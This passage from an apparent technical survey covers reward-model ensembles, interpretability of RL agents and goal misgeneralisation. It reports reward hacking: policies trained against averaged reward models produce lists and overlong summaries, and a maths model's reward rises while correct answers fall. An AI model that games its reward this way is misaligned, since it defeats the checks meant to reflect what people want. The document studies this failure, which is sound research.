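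Combining reward models helped. Eisenstein and colleagues had reward models choose the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model judged how often the chosen summary was better than one from the initial policy:

| Reward model used to choose | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% |
| Average of five, same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Average of five, different pretraining runs | 90% |

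Preference pairs determine a reward model's scores only up to a constant for each prompt, so some ways of combining scores from different models can go wrong. Suppose one model gives two answers scores of 11 and 10, and another gives them 1 and 2. A cautious designer might use the lower score for each answer, but both lower scores come from the second model, so the first has no influence. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty in training that kept the scores for each pair centred near zero.

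Averaging did not remove mistakes that all the reward models shared. About 8% of the answers in the preference data for a chat assistant were lists, but after training against the average of five reward models, about half of the policy's answers were lists. In the summarisation task, summaries became twice as long. The preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, so training had amplified a weak pattern that every reward model had learned.

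A simple calculation shows why adding more models cannot fix this. Suppose the error of each of $n$ reward models on some answer has a shared part $b$ and an independent part with variance $\sigma^2$. The mean squared error of their average is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With $b = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, this is 1.25 for one model, 0.45 for five and 0.26 for a hundred, and it cannot fall below 0.25. The disagreement between the models depends only on $\sigma$, so if $\sigma$ is small, the models will give nearly the same wrong score.

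Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that as the number $n$ of independently trained reward models grows, the true reward of a policy optimised against their average approaches a limit at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. This limit is the best achievable reward for a given KL penalty if the reward models are right on average, but if they share a bias, the policy optimises the biased score.

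The members of an ensemble are most likely to make the same mistakes far from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble estimates its uncertainty well on answers near the boundary between good and bad, but is overconfident on very unfamiliar answers, where all its members may extrapolate in the same direction. Optimisation pushes the policy towards these unfamiliar answers.

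Later experiments showed the same limit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve mathematics problems from the judgements of several other models. Using several judges gave a smoother reward than using one, but late in training the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that when judges have related data and designs, adding more of them increases the number of votes more than the amount of information.

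The same problem can affect the final test. Eisenstein and colleagues found more over-optimisation with a judge that had not been trained on their preference data than with the larger reward model, which had been trained on it.

### Looking inside the value function

Interpretability researchers examine a network's internal activity to find out which features it uses. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues identified features in a CoinRun agent's network that responded to objects such as coins and enemies, and measured how much each contributed to the value estimate. When they edited the network to make the agent blind to particular hazards, it failed more often because of those hazards. This editing experiment is better evidence than an attribution map alone because it tests a prediction about behaviour.

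They also found that features were easier to interpret in agents that had trained on more levels. However, finding a clear coin detector and a clear wall detector would not show which one matters when the coin and the wall are in different places. If both raise the value estimate in ordinary levels, researchers still have to separate their effects, as Langosco and colleagues did by comparing the critic's estimates with and without a coin.

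Wang and colleagues looked for the source of KataGo's weakness by comparing two positions that differed only by a single stone that determined whether the ring was complete. The network's activity was similar for both positions at layer 25 but differed strongly in a few channels at layer 26. Training on ring positions changed the activity of those channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

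This suggests that the repair acted on the relevant part of the network. But the comparison could not show that rings of other shapes would still defeat the repaired network. Researchers discovered this only by training new adversaries. Wang and colleagues also had to know about the ring attack before they could choose the two positions.

### Predicting goals from training history

If designers could predict from a training plan what an agent will pursue, they could choose a better plan before running it. Brown and Young studied this with 298 agents in small mazes. They trained each agent to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross. Some then trained on a second goal, and some mazes also contained a distracting object. The 24 test objects included one colour and two shapes that were never goals in training. Each agent played 100 episodes in each of 276 test environments, one for every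 possible pair of objects.

They first checked whether each agent's choices were consistent. They gave every object a score, with a larger difference meaning a stronger preference, and fitted the scores to three quarters of the agent's choices. The scores then correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This shows that the agents had fairly coherent preferences, even between objects they never had to compare in training. But because the scores came from the agent's own choices in the test environments, the result doesn't show that anyone could have predicted those preferences from training.

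For that, Brown and Young built a second model, which has to work from the training history alone. It treats an object's value as the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. Training on a goal raises the values of the goal's features, and of related features, until the goal reaches a set value $1/\tau$. If all values start at zero, training on goal $g$ gives another object $o$ the value

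$$V(o) = \frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{o^\top M g}{g^\top M g},$$

where $o$ and $g$ are lists of features and the matrix $M$ records how strongly training on one feature affects another.

With the fitted parameters, $1/\tau$ is about 1.43. After training on a red cross, a blue cross has a value of 0.90 and a red ring 0.35. An agent choosing between these two should go to the blue cross 50% of the time, the red ring 29%, and neither 21%. This calculation omits the full model's slightly negative starting value. In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour.

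The model uses the same 57 fitted numbers for all the agents. It correctly predicted which object an agent preferred in 87.7% of clear cases, or 79.0% when Brown and Young left out episodes that reached neither object. Both figures come from the agents they had used to fit the model. They also tested it on new training histories, measuring the KL divergence between predicted and observed choices:

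| Test | Model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Agents used for fitting | 0.151 | 0.368 |
| Agents with held-out training histories | 0.153 | 0.368 |
| Fitted to agents with one goal, tested on agents with two | 0.185 | 0.378 |

The first two rows are almost equal, so the model barely overfits. The last row is the most relevant to misgeneralisation, because the model had never been fitted to agents trained the way the test agents were. A version of the model that ignored the order of the two goals did nearly as well on held-out histories (0.155), so the order had only a small effect on most preferences.

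It is unclear how far this extends beyond small mazes. All the agents used one network design and one training algorithm, with at most two goals and a single random seed for each training history. The objects differed only in colour and shape, and Brown and Young gave the model each object's colour and shape. In CoinRun, someone would first have to identify the coin, the wall and the direction of travel as the features to compare. The study also measured the agents' choices but not their critics' value estimates, which may generalise differently.

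### What the training data cannot settle

No method can detect or prevent every misgeneralisation using the training distribution alone. If the coin is always in cell 10, the training data are the same whether the reward comes from reaching the coin or from reaching the right-hand end of the corridor, so the data cannot show that the coin matters.

The missing information usually comes from a guess about the shift. Someone decides whether the coin should move, which levels a generator can produce, or which features to test. An ensemble requires a less specific guess, but its members still have to differ in the right way. Even a correct guess may not be enough. KataGo's developer knew that rings were the problem and could generate as many as he liked, but the program still lost to new kinds of ring.

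An agent could also ask for help when a situation looks unfamiliar. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* mentions research by Trinh and colleagues on agents that can consult an expert at a penalty. This does not require predicting the exact shift, but every new CoinRun level is unfamiliar in some respect. To ask at the right moments, the agent would need to distinguish changes in the coin's position, which matter, from changes in the background, which do not.
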